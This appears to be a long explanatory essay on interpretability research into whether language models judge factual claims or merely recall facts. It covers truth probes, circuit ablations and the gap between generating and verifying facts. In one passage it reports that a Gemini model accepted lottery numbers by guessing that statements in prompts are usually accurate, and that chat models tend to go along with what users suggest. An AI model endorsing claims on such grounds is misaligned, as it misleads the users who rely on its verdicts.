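Before normalization, the difference in length between true and false vectors does not give linear probes a truth direction, because no weighted sum of a vector's components can separate all the true pairs from all the false ones. For example, the vectors at the stated object for the true pairs France with Paris and Italy with Rome add up to the same total as those for the false pairs France with Rome and Italy with Paris. A linear probe must therefore give the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't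 score both true pairs above a threshold and both false ones below it. The example of Clara's and Paul's birthplaces and citizenships showed the same limit of pure addition.

Normalization, which divides the vector by its length, removes this obstacle. At the stated object, the vector includes the token's own input direction and a direction that marks its position in the sequence. Attention adds half of the sum from the table, because it averages over two tokens. If we leave out some further position terms, the squared length is 2 after a true pair and $2 + 4/4 = 3$ after a false one. Normalizing therefore reduces the position component from 1 to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ after a true pair and to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ after a false one. A probe that uses only this component can now separate every true pair from every false one.

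The same division affects the next prediction. Suppose "Japan" follows the first pair. With the same simplifications, the scores of the candidate objects are:

| Candidate | After "France Paris Japan" | After "France Rome Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rome | 0 | −0.24 |
| any other city | 0 | 0 |

After the true pair, "Tokyo" has the highest score by a clear margin. After the false pair, its score is lower because the vector is longer, and it ties with "Paris", which the network recalled for "France" and which the stated object did not cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this tie for the general form of the matrix. The network's prediction is therefore less certain after a false pair, which reduces its loss because the second object in a false sequence is random.

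Normalization also seems to affect confidence in GPT-2 Small. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the model's last layer that have large weights but hardly favor any particular token. They seem to affect how spread out the model's predictions are, and much of their effect passes through normalization. This makes the last step of the small network's mechanism more plausible in larger models, but it isn't evidence that these neurons respond to false claims.

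### Recall first, truth signal later

The parts of the matrix appear at different times during training. In a network with 20 facts, the link from each subject to its correct object formed first, then the subtractions, and then the link from each object back to its subject.

A mathematical analysis of a slightly simpler network suggests why the subtractions form. Normalization divides the vector by its length, so any part that doesn't help the prediction lowers the score of the right answer. When the network has to predict "Tokyo" after "France Paris Japan", the recalled "Paris" adds length without helping. The word "Paris" in the text is a reliable cue for removing it, so the network learns to use the stated object to cancel the recalled one.

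In this analysis, false sequences contribute almost nothing to the learned weights. Ravfogel and colleagues also found in experiments that the simple network separates true pairs from false ones even if it trains only on true sequences. So a truth signal can be a by-product of making predictions from accurate text, without any clustering of falsehoods.

When the network also learns where to direct its attention, however, training on only true sequences ($\rho = 1$) produces no truth signal. The network needs only "Japan" to predict "Tokyo", and it soon learns to ignore the first pair. Ravfogel and colleagues show that training shifts attention away from that pair, but their argument doesn't explain why the signal appears when a few sequences are false. The signal forms even when only one sequence in a thousand is false, though it takes longer.

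The main experiments used networks of this second kind, in which all the weights are trainable. They had to memorize 512 subjects, with 99 percent of the training sequences true, and training lasted for 50,000 batches of 128 sequences. The researchers regularly tested linear probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences. Training had two phases:

1. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorized the facts. It gave the right object for more than 99 percent of the true sequences. After a false first pair, it still gave the memorized object a probability of nearly 1.
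2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a linear truth signal emerged abruptly. At about the same time, the probability of the memorized object began to fall in false sequences.

For thousands of batches, these networks had nearly perfect recall but no linear truth signal. A probe could have missed a signal in some other form, but the network's predictions also didn't depend on whether the first pair was true. The network trained only on true sequences never developed the signal. Both cases count against the view that recall is already judgment, if judging means responding to a stated claim. Someone who holds that view can still reply, as in the example of Chicago as Obama's birthplace, that the network judges its own prediction to be true.

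In one-layer networks with trainable attention, probes detected the signal well at the second subject, where the network predicts the second object, but did little better than chance at the first stated object. With 512 facts and 128-component vectors, the AUROC was 0.96 at the second subject and 0.57 at the first object. With 4,096 facts and 64-component vectors, the AUROC at the second subject fell to 0.75. The narrowest networks, with 32 components, did not develop the signal.

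In four of five three-layer networks, the signal formed at the first stated object, and attention then copied it to the second subject. This is closer to what Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B, where activations at the end of a statement influenced the model's later verdict. It also makes the comparison a separate step whose result other parts of the network can use.

### Testing the account on real text and larger models

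Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers on natural-language statements from CounterFact. The models had MLPs and two attention heads per layer, and most had two to nine layers. Each false statement replaced the correct object with another of the same kind, so a false claim about someone's workplace still named a plausible workplace. Each training example joined two random statements that were both true or both false.

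The same phases appeared for all five relations tested, with fast memorization followed by a truth signal and lower confidence after false statements. By the end of training, linear probes on the last layer separated true from false examples almost perfectly. But each network trained on only one relation, so the experiment doesn't show that a signal learned from workplaces would also work for birthplaces. The researchers also built the clustering of true and false statements into the data, so the result can't show how common such clustering is in ordinary text.

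They then tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, on statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was typically lower by a factor of 4.55 when two false statements came before the test sentence than when two true ones did. Such a drop would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.13. If the two contexts differed only in which language they matched with each person, the model must have responded in some way to whether the matches were correct.

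Truth probes were also more than 95 percent accurate in the model's middle and late layers. The researchers took the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements at layer 11 and added three times this difference to the activations there. The correct language then tended to become more probable, even after false statements. The signal could therefore partly explain why false statements reduce the model's confidence. But an intervention that only strengthened recalled objects would have the same effect. This is therefore weaker evidence of a truth signal than Marks and Tegmark's experiments, in which a similar change reversed verdicts on stated claims.

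Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases during the ordinary training of another large model, Pythia-6.9B, using versions saved along the way. They gave each version prompts of four statements, with either a true or a false context before the last one, and measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly. They also trained a probe to tell whether the context was true. The final column below shows how much entropy increased when the context was false instead of true. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are.

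| Training step | Correct completions (%) | Probe AUROC | Entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7 | 0.76 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues consider this a slower version of the two phases. Recall rises quickly and then levels off, while the entropy difference keeps growing. But the probe's score improves while the model is still memorizing, so Pythia has no stage where recall is nearly complete but the truth signal is absent. The researchers suggest this is because Pythia constantly encounters new facts during training. If so, each fact could still go through the two phases at its own time, but averages over many facts can't confirm this. Fine-tuning experiments could also test whether models learn to produce a new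 fact before they can verify it.

Truth became linearly readable in the small networks only after normalization, but in Pythia the signal grew gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalization created it. They write that the small networks' mechanism is unlikely to apply to real language models, and present it as a proof of concept that comparing a recalled object with a stated one can produce a truth signal.

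### Whether a mismatch signal is a judgment

The signal in the small networks passes the first two tests of judgment. It changes when "Rome" replaces "Paris" as the stated capital of France, and the same weights produce a short vector for a match and a long one for a mismatch. It is therefore closer to a judgment than known-entity features, which respond to the subject but not the object.

The matrix contains only links between pairs of tokens, as an advocate of the association-only view can point out, but the network combines these links. "France" leads to "Paris" and "Rome" leads to "Italy", and the length of the remaining vector depends on whether these associations agree. This is more than retrieving one word from another, although the network needs no further concept of truth to do it.

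The third test, on wordings and negation, is the hardest for this signal to pass. The artificial data has only one way to state a fact and no word for "not", so the signal corresponds to the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues found. Nothing in the mechanism would reverse the signal for a negated claim.

The signal handles incompatible claims well if every subject has a single right answer. It compares each stated object with the same recalled one, so it can't treat both Paris and Rome as the capital of France. Subjects with several correct objects are harder. Suppose the network recalled Switzerland's languages in proportion to the invented shares in the earlier table, from 0.57 for German down to 0.03 for Romansh, and then subtracted the stated language. The squared length of the remainder would be 0.28 for German, 0.88 for French and 1.36 for Romansh. It would be 1.42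 for Norwegian, which is wrong, so the network would hardly distinguish a correct but rarely mentioned language from a false one.

The network also learns to treat as "true" whatever its training text most often pairs with a subject. If that text usually named Sydney as Australia's capital, "Canberra" would produce the mismatch. The signal could still be a judgment, but the small networks can't show whether it tracks truth or what most texts claim.

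The signal guides later processing, as the fifth test requires. After a false claim about France, the network gives the correct answer about Japan less probability, and training rewards this because the rest of a false sequence is usually wrong as well. This is a reasonable response to an unreliable source, much as a reader might stop trusting an article after finding an obvious error. But a person who rejected the claim that Rome is the capital of France would also reject what follows from it, such as the claim that the French parliament meets in Rome. The network can't draw such conclusions because it has no facts that depend on one another.

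## Circuit comparisons between recalling and judging

The small networks recall an object and subtract the stated one. If large models verify facts in a similar way, verification should depend on the parts that recall the object and on other parts that completion doesn't need. Researchers can test this by finding the circuit behind each task, disabling one circuit and measuring performance on both tasks again.

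The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the grades language models give to text can change with the answer format. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To explain such cases, the researchers traced the components behind the ratings in five openly available models, then tested whether factual knowledge depends on the same components.

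### Estimating the importance of every connection

A circuit includes the connections between its components, called edges. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 edges, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates for a single grading task. Disabling them one at a time would take too long. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

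1. As in causal tracing, the researchers compare a clean run with a corrupted one. Here the clean prompt might ask for a rating of a grammatical sentence from 1 to 5, while the corrupted prompt contains an ungrammatical sentence of the same length.
2. They compute the gradient, which measures how much the rating would change if the input to each component changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this for every component.
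3. For each edge, they multiply the difference in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component.

The score of an edge from sender $S$ to receiver $R$ is therefore

$$(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla R$$

If the sender's output differs by 2 units between the prompts and each unit would raise the expected rating by 0.3 points, the edge scores 0.6. The highest-scoring edges, for example the top 200, make up the circuit.

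This calculation assumes that the rating changes at a constant rate. Hanna and colleagues point out that the gradient can be close to zero at the starting point even when the full change would have a large effect, so the method can miss important edges. Researchers therefore have to test a circuit's faithfulness by checking that it still produces the behavior when the rest of the network receives corrupted activations. Feldhus and colleagues started from the corrupted run and restored only the top edges. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all the difference in ratings.

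### The Latent Evaluator

The five tasks were to assess a sentence's grammar, whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is and how positive a review is. Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuit for each task in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a verdict in words such as "Yes" or "No". They call the components common to both formats the Latent Evaluator, and those specific to one format the Task Formatters. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analyzed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the verdict circuit.

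The circuits for different tasks also overlapped. The usual measure divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 80 components each, with 60 in common, would score 60 percent because they share 60 of their 100 distinct components. In Gemma-3-12B, the grammar and hypothesis circuits scored 61 percent, and the grammar and helpfulness circuits 49 percent.

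Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the evaluator carries an assessment that both formats use by copying its activations from a prompt with a high rating into a verdict prompt about a poor example. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to the positive answer in at least 99 percent of cases on four tasks and 66 percent on the fifth. The other models were much less consistent, and on the hypothesis task none changed its verdict in more than 5 percent of cases. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute this to the formatters, but say that the evaluator's activations could themselves depend on the format in these models. The evidence for a shared assessment is therefore good in Qwen2.5-7B but uncertain in the other models.

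### What happens to facts without the evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues next set the outputs of the evaluator's components to zero and tested the models' factual knowledge. One test used CREAK, a dataset of claims about named people and things, with the question "Is this claim true or false?" Another used 300 completion prompts from PopQA. As a control, they removed the same number of heads and MLPs, chosen at random from outside the evaluator, and averaged the results of three trials. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

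| Model | CREAK, intact | CREAK, no evaluator | CREAK, random removal | PopQA, intact | PopQA, no evaluator | PopQA, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

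In Qwen2.5-7B, the evaluator consists of one attention head and nine of the model's 28 MLP layers. Without them, the model still classified 84.0 percent of the claims correctly, but removing random components reduced it to guessing. Removing eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 MLP layers reduced that model to guessing, but so did the control, so the loss may reflect general damage.

Feldhus and colleagues count CREAK among their knowledge tests because they expect it to depend mainly on retrieving facts. But in CREAK the model labels stated claims true or false, which is verification. The result for Qwen2.5-7B therefore suggests that this model can verify factual claims without components that it uses to grade text. It doesn't separate judging from recalling. Verifying a claim and grading text are both "judging" in ordinary language, but a study of one may reveal little about the other.

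Even this separation is less certain than it looks in the table. To show that ratings depend on the evaluator, Feldhus and colleagues replaced its edges one by one with activations from the corrupted prompt. This differs from setting whole components to zero, and it pushes the model towards the corrupted prompt's rating. They also found that verdicts in words were much less affected than ratings. CREAK requires a verdict in words, which may explain some of its resilience. A fairer comparison would be to zero the same components and test the model on both true-or-false claims and yes-or-no questions about grammar.

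If Qwen2.5-7B has a mechanism for judging whether claims are true, it must be able to work without these components. The ablation doesn't show that such a mechanism exists. The model could be responding to how well the subject and object fit together, as the polarity-sensitive direction does, or other components could be taking over from the ablated ones.

### Completion suffers more than verification

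The PopQA results give a more direct comparison between completing and verifying. With the evaluator removed, Qwen2.5-7B completed only 4.7 percent of the prompts correctly, although it still verified claims as well as before. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall in this model doesn't pass through the evaluator, because random removal did just as much damage. But random removal left only 3.4 percent of completions correct, so removing the evaluator could hardly have done more damage, and the control can't show whether completion depends on the evaluator in particular.

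The two Gemma models allow a better test, since random removal left both of their tasks nearly intact. Scores on the two tasks have different starting points, because guessing gives about 50 percent on CREAK and almost nothing on PopQA. One can put the losses on a common scale by computing

$$\text{damage} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{score from guessing}}$$

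Removing the evaluator from Gemma-3-12B caused 18 percent damage to completion and 3 percent to verification. In Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 22 percent and zero. Some MLPs in the evaluator evidently help these models complete facts, but the models can verify claims nearly as well without them.

This seems to count against the view that recall already is judgment, since the two would then be expected to fail together, but the tests used different facts and differ in difficulty. To complete a PopQA prompt, a model has to rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary, whereas on CREAK it only has to choose between two answers. A weakened link from Beats Music to Apple might no longer rank "Apple" first but still be strong enough to favor "true" when the prompt names Apple. Completion would then fail first even if both tasks used the same link.

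### Shared components without dependence

Feldhus and colleagues traced what they call factual-recall circuits, using CREAK and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Both datasets require a verdict, so these are verification circuits and don't show which components the models use to complete a fact. The researchers computed how much of the Latent Evaluator each circuit included, which would be about 5 percent by chance. The table shows results for circuits of 200 edges, with the number of prompt pairs used to trace them in brackets.

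| Circuit | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CREAK (100 pairs) | 91.9 | 48.7 |
| CREAK (200 pairs) | 78.4 | 64.1 |
| StrategyQA (100 pairs) | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| StrategyQA (200 pairs) | 75.7 | 89.7 |

On CREAK, Gemma-3-12B's circuit included more of the evaluator than Qwen2.5-7B's, which Feldhus and colleagues take as a sign that knowledge and evaluation are more entangled in Gemma. But removing the evaluator lowered Gemma's CREAK score by only one point, even though the CREAK circuit contains most of it. The model may have other routes to the same answer, like the redundant recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found.

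Hanna and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 that shared many components with known reference circuits but didn't reproduce the model's behavior faithfully. They conclude that measuring overlap is "no substitute for measuring faithfulness". The amount of overlap between completion and verification, whether large or small, therefore wouldn't establish whether they are one process, just as the components shared by answers and confidence didn't. Even if the overlap were small, a single shared component could be essential to both.

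Removing the evaluator did sharply reduce Gemma-3-12B's performance on multiple-choice exam questions. Its clinical knowledge score fell from 79 to 18 percent, whereas removing random components lowered it to 56 percent. Removing only the evaluator's three attention heads lowered the score to 63 percent, while completion stayed at 60 percent and CREAK at 78 percent. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that choosing the best of several answers uses the model's components for evaluation. The three heads are in the model's last three layers, so they may also help to output the chosen option.

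### Recall compared with reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) used ablations in both directions, which a comparison of completion and verification also needs. They compared 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", with 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles that require a model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

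Researchers identified one group of components in Qwen2.5-7B that was more active in recall tasks and another that was more active in reasoning tasks, then disabled each group in turn. Disabling the recall group lowered recall accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning accuracy by 2 percent. Disabling the reasoning group lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 percent and recall accuracy by 3 percent. Disabling randomly chosen components lowered accuracy by 2 percent on each kind of task.

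With 30 questions per group, a 15 percent loss is four or five answers. Fartale and colleagues say that early layers serve recall and later layers serve reasoning, but two of the three layers that consistently favored reasoning were layers 1 and 2. Their abstract reports the same pattern in the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, but their methods section describes experiments on only one Qwen model.

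Even a larger version of this study wouldn't isolate judgment. One of the reasoning questions states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model has to combine the two claims and answer with a name, without accepting or rejecting either claim.

### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test would use the same triples for both tasks. Researchers would trace one circuit on "Beats Music is owned by" and another on "Beats Music is owned by Apple. True or false?", with "Google" replacing "Apple" for the false version. They would then disable each circuit and measure performance on both tasks, removing random components from the same layers as a control. They would also need to match the tasks for difficulty, because accuracy differs between producing and verifying facts, a difference that *The Future of Facts* (2026)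 examines.

The possible results would favor different accounts:

| Account | Disabling the completion circuit | Disabling parts used only for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Recall already is judgment | harms both tasks | changes at most how the model expresses its verdict |
| Recall is an ingredient of judgment | harms both tasks | harms only verification |
| Verdicts don't depend on recall | harms only completion | harms only verification |

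The association-only view makes no firm prediction, because the word "true" could itself be a learned response to a familiar pair of names. The second row also doesn't establish that the additional parts form a judgment, since they might only translate a match into the word "true". Researchers would still have to test how these parts handle negation and whether they affect later decisions.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on fact triples, but a few have run similar ones. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to true-or-false verdicts on triples such as "Soil absorbs oil". Without special training, GPT-2 performed poorly and the tracing showed no clear pattern. After Gupta and colleagues trained it on the task, activations at the subject, verb and object all influenced its verdicts. A verdict on the whole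 claim would require an effect at the object. But the training may have created the mechanism, and the task was to judge whether an event is plausible, which doesn't require recalling a particular object.

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) examines a model that combines numbers to reach a target. It identifies 33 attention heads that attend to the target when the model's calculation is correct, and reports that disabling such heads can stop the model from verifying its answer. But the prompt states the target, so the model doesn't have to recall it.

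The nearest equivalent, also in arithmetic, is *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025). In four small models, it traced separate circuits for computing a sum and for checking one. A typical prompt contained a solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say whether it was valid. All four models always computed the sum correctly when completing the equation themselves. But to check a solution, they relied on attention heads that compare the equation's result with the final answer. If both numbers were 16, the models usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12 percent of such cases correctly.

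The models made this mistake because the checking took place in the middle layers, while the correct sum became readable only in higher ones, too late for the check to use it. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added a vector from layer 22 of the Qwen model to layer 1 at the next digit, the model's accuracy on these cases improved by around 81 percent. So a model that can produce the right answer may not use it when checking a claim.

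The same problem could affect facts. In a transformer, attention in a middle layer can't read what a higher layer has computed at an earlier token. If "Apple" becomes the prediction at "by" only in a high layer, the middle layers at "Google" can't access that result. But they can access the enriched vector for Beats Music, which forms in much lower layers. A network could therefore compare Google with the stored information about Beats Music without using the answer it would have given.

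## Behavioral tests of producing, verifying and changing a fact

In the arithmetic experiments, models that always computed the right sum often failed to use it when checking a stated one. With facts, a model can also fail in the opposite way, accepting the right answer when a prompt states it but failing to produce that answer when asked. The difference between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to verify them is called the generation-verification gap. Researchers can measure it just by asking questions, so they can also study commercial models whose internals they can't access.

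In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre traced how the gap develops. To control what the models had learned, they invented 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, for a total of 1,500 training sentences. They then trained two chat models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training sentences contained no questions, so any ability to answer questions about the facts had to come from the statements.

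### Scoring production and verification

The generation score is the average probability that a model $m$ gives the correct answer $y^*$ to a question about subject $x$ and relation $r$:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P_m(y^* \mid x, r)\bigr]$$

A verification score has to reward rejecting wrong answers as well as accepting right ones, since a model that accepted everything would otherwise look perfect. If $\alpha$ is the share of wrong claims among those a user proposes, and $\tilde{y}$ is a plausible wrong answer, the score is

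$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(\text{true} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(\text{false} \mid x, r, \tilde{y})\bigr]$$

A model could still do well by always giving the more common verdict. The corrected score therefore subtracts what this strategy would earn:

$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

If only 10 percent of claims are wrong, a model that always answers "true" has a $U_V$ of 0.9 and a corrected score of zero. Davidson and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 0.5. At that setting, a model that accepts 80 percent of correct claims and rejects 88 percent of wrong ones has a $U_V$ of 0.84, which is 0.34 better than guessing. Even a perfect verifier gets a corrected score of only 0.5, whereas a perfect generator gets 1, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

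### Learning, forgetting and updating

In all four families and at both sizes, verification improved before generation. For part of the training, a model could verify facts well above chance while producing hardly any of them. The order was reversed in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, which memorized facts long before they developed a truth signal. More training usually closed the gap between verification and generation, but it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model.

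The ability to verify the facts also lasted longer. When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers. The models' verification scores declined more gradually and leveled off higher, especially in the larger models.

To update the fact, the researchers then replaced the original answer with a new one in every paraphrase and trained the models only on the rewritten sentences. The models began to produce the new answer and almost entirely stopped producing the old one. But when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

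This counts against the view that producing an answer is the same as judging the matching claim true. If it were, a model that had stopped producing the old cure should also have stopped accepting it.

Accepting both answers is less clearly a failure of coherence, because a disease can have two cures, and one of the training sentences calls Hoibalbali "a cure". Nothing in the new sentences withdrew the old claim, so a careful human reader might also accept both. The fourth test of judgment concerns incompatible claims, so it needs relations that allow only one answer, such as the final score of a game.

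### How far recognition could explain the results

There is a simple way to get an update that changes the answer but leaves the old verdict in place. Suppose the model has a single number, $s(x, r, y)$, for how strongly an answer goes with a question. Producing an answer and verifying one would then use that number differently:

$$\text{produce } \arg\max_y\, s(x, r, y) \qquad\qquad \text{accept } y \text{ if } s(x, r, y) > \delta$$

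The model produces whichever answer is strongest, but it verifies an answer by comparing its strength with a fixed threshold $\delta$. Suppose the threshold is 3, and after the update the new cure has a strength of 9 and the old one 5. The model produces the new cure but accepts both, because verification never compares the two claims with each other.

The order of learning and forgetting fits this explanation too. To produce "Hoibalbali", a model has to get every token right. If the name took five tokens and each had a probability of 0.6, the whole name would have a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. A yes-or-no verdict takes one token, so a link too weak to produce the name could still be enough for a correct verdict, as with the weakened link from Beats Music to Apple. The model would then learn to verify a fact before it could produce it, and lose that ability later, without verification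 being a different kind of process. On this reading, the model reaches a verdict by recognizing a familiar pairing, as the association-only view would predict.

The study's control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, rule out the crudest version of that view. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its level before training, so the models had not started to accept the drug as a cure for every disease. But a model that only recognized the pair of names, without judging the claim, would also pass this control. Training on sentences such as "Hoibalbali does not cure malaria" would help distinguish recognizing the names from judging the claim, because the names would be a familiar pair even though the claim that the drug cures malaria was false, but the researchers trained the models only on affirmative statements.

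The prompts also told the models to reason in writing before they answered, so a model could write down the cure it recalled and compare it with the proposed one. The model would then be using recall to reach a verdict, as the ingredient view predicts, but the comparison would take place in the written text and need not occur within a single pass through the network.

Chat models may also accept an answer because they tend to go along with what a user suggests. To reduce this effect, Davidson and colleagues asked each verification question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. This detects a habit of writing "True", but not a habit of endorsing whatever the prompt proposes. The latter habit is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it should have led the models to accept the claim in the malaria question too.

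### Prices, scores and songs

To see whether the pattern extends to larger models, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, then flagship models. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The media cover stock prices heavily and old lottery numbers hardly at all. To make a wrong claim, they changed the price by a small amount, the score by 1 to 10 points, or two of the five lottery numbers.

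For the oldest and least covered events, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify some facts they couldn't produce, and with the most coverage they could do both. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced half the scores correctly but accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones.

The pattern is different in the averages over all three datasets. The last column below gives the acceptance of correct claims minus the acceptance of wrong ones.

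| Model | Answers produced correctly | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

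A model that knows a share $k$ of the facts completely and accepts any other claim with probability $a$ will accept correct claims at a rate of $k + (1-k)a$ and wrong ones at a rate of $(1-k)a$. The difference is $k$, the share of answers it can produce. The models come close to this prediction, except for GPT 5.4 nano, which refused many of the questions. Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 0.28 for GPT 5.4, but for this comparison they use the score without the correction for guessing, and guessing alone would produce a gap of about that size. The commercial models' averages are therefore weak evidence for a separate ability to verify. The basketball scores and the invented facts are better evidence, because there verification exceeded what guessing would explain.

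The same figures allow a test of coherence. A game has only one final score and a trading day only one closing price, so accepting both the correct value and a wrong one is a contradiction. The researchers asked about both for every fact, and the share of facts for which a model accepted both has to satisfy

$$P(\text{both accepted}) \ge P(\text{correct accepted}) + P(\text{wrong accepted}) - 1$$

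For GPT 5.4, the formula implies that the model accepted two incompatible answers for at least 18 percent of facts, on average across the datasets. With higher reasoning effort, this minimum rose to about 29 percent, and for GPT 5.4 mini it rose to nearly half. The formula gives no minimum for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model may have been much more consistent.

Some of these acceptances had little to do with the facts. In one response about the lottery, a Gemini model wrote that it had no access to a database and accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another, it wrote that the numbers might have been made up as a test. Both verdicts came from a guess about the person asking. None of the models refused to verify a claim, although several often refused to answer the matching open question.

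A fourth dataset covered songs on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart. The models had to reject false claims that a song held a certain rank in a certain week. They rejected claims about a random top-ten song more reliably than claims about a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later. Davidson and colleagues regard this as a trace of the multi-verse state. But Gemini 3 Flash had about as much difficulty with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, so lingering outdated facts can't be the only cause. The model may have linked each song with a rank and an approximate date. This is another form of recognition, and it leads the model to accept claims that can't all be true.

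### Facts that models store but can't reach

A gap between production and verification could mean that a model has stored a fact in some form but can't always retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and retrieval separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight responses per question.

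For a question $q$, let $g(q)$ be the share of correct responses among those that were clearly right or wrong. A model has encoded a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of two tasks, $\mathcal{E}_f$, that begin with the original Wikipedia passage. One cuts the passage off just before the answer, and the other ends with a question. The model knows the fact if it passes all four questions in a second set, $\mathcal{Q}_f$, which come without the passage:

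$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in \mathcal{Q}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

This use of "know" is much stricter than Petroni and colleagues' definition, which required only one successful completion. Under the stricter use, a completion in a familiar context shows only that the model has stored something.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without written reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 percent in the second.

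Part of the difference between encoding and knowledge comes from their definitions. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two 99 percent of the time but all four only 66 percent of the time. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the effect. It also doesn't explain why recall varies so much with a page's popularity.

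Two of the four questions reverse the fact. A Wikipedia article might report that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reversed one asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B, which they called the reversal curse. The result suggested that models store a fact in one direction only.

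In a study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when questions were in the direct form and 74 percent when they were reversed. When the questions offered four possible answers, the reversed form was easier than the direct one for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse affects only recall.

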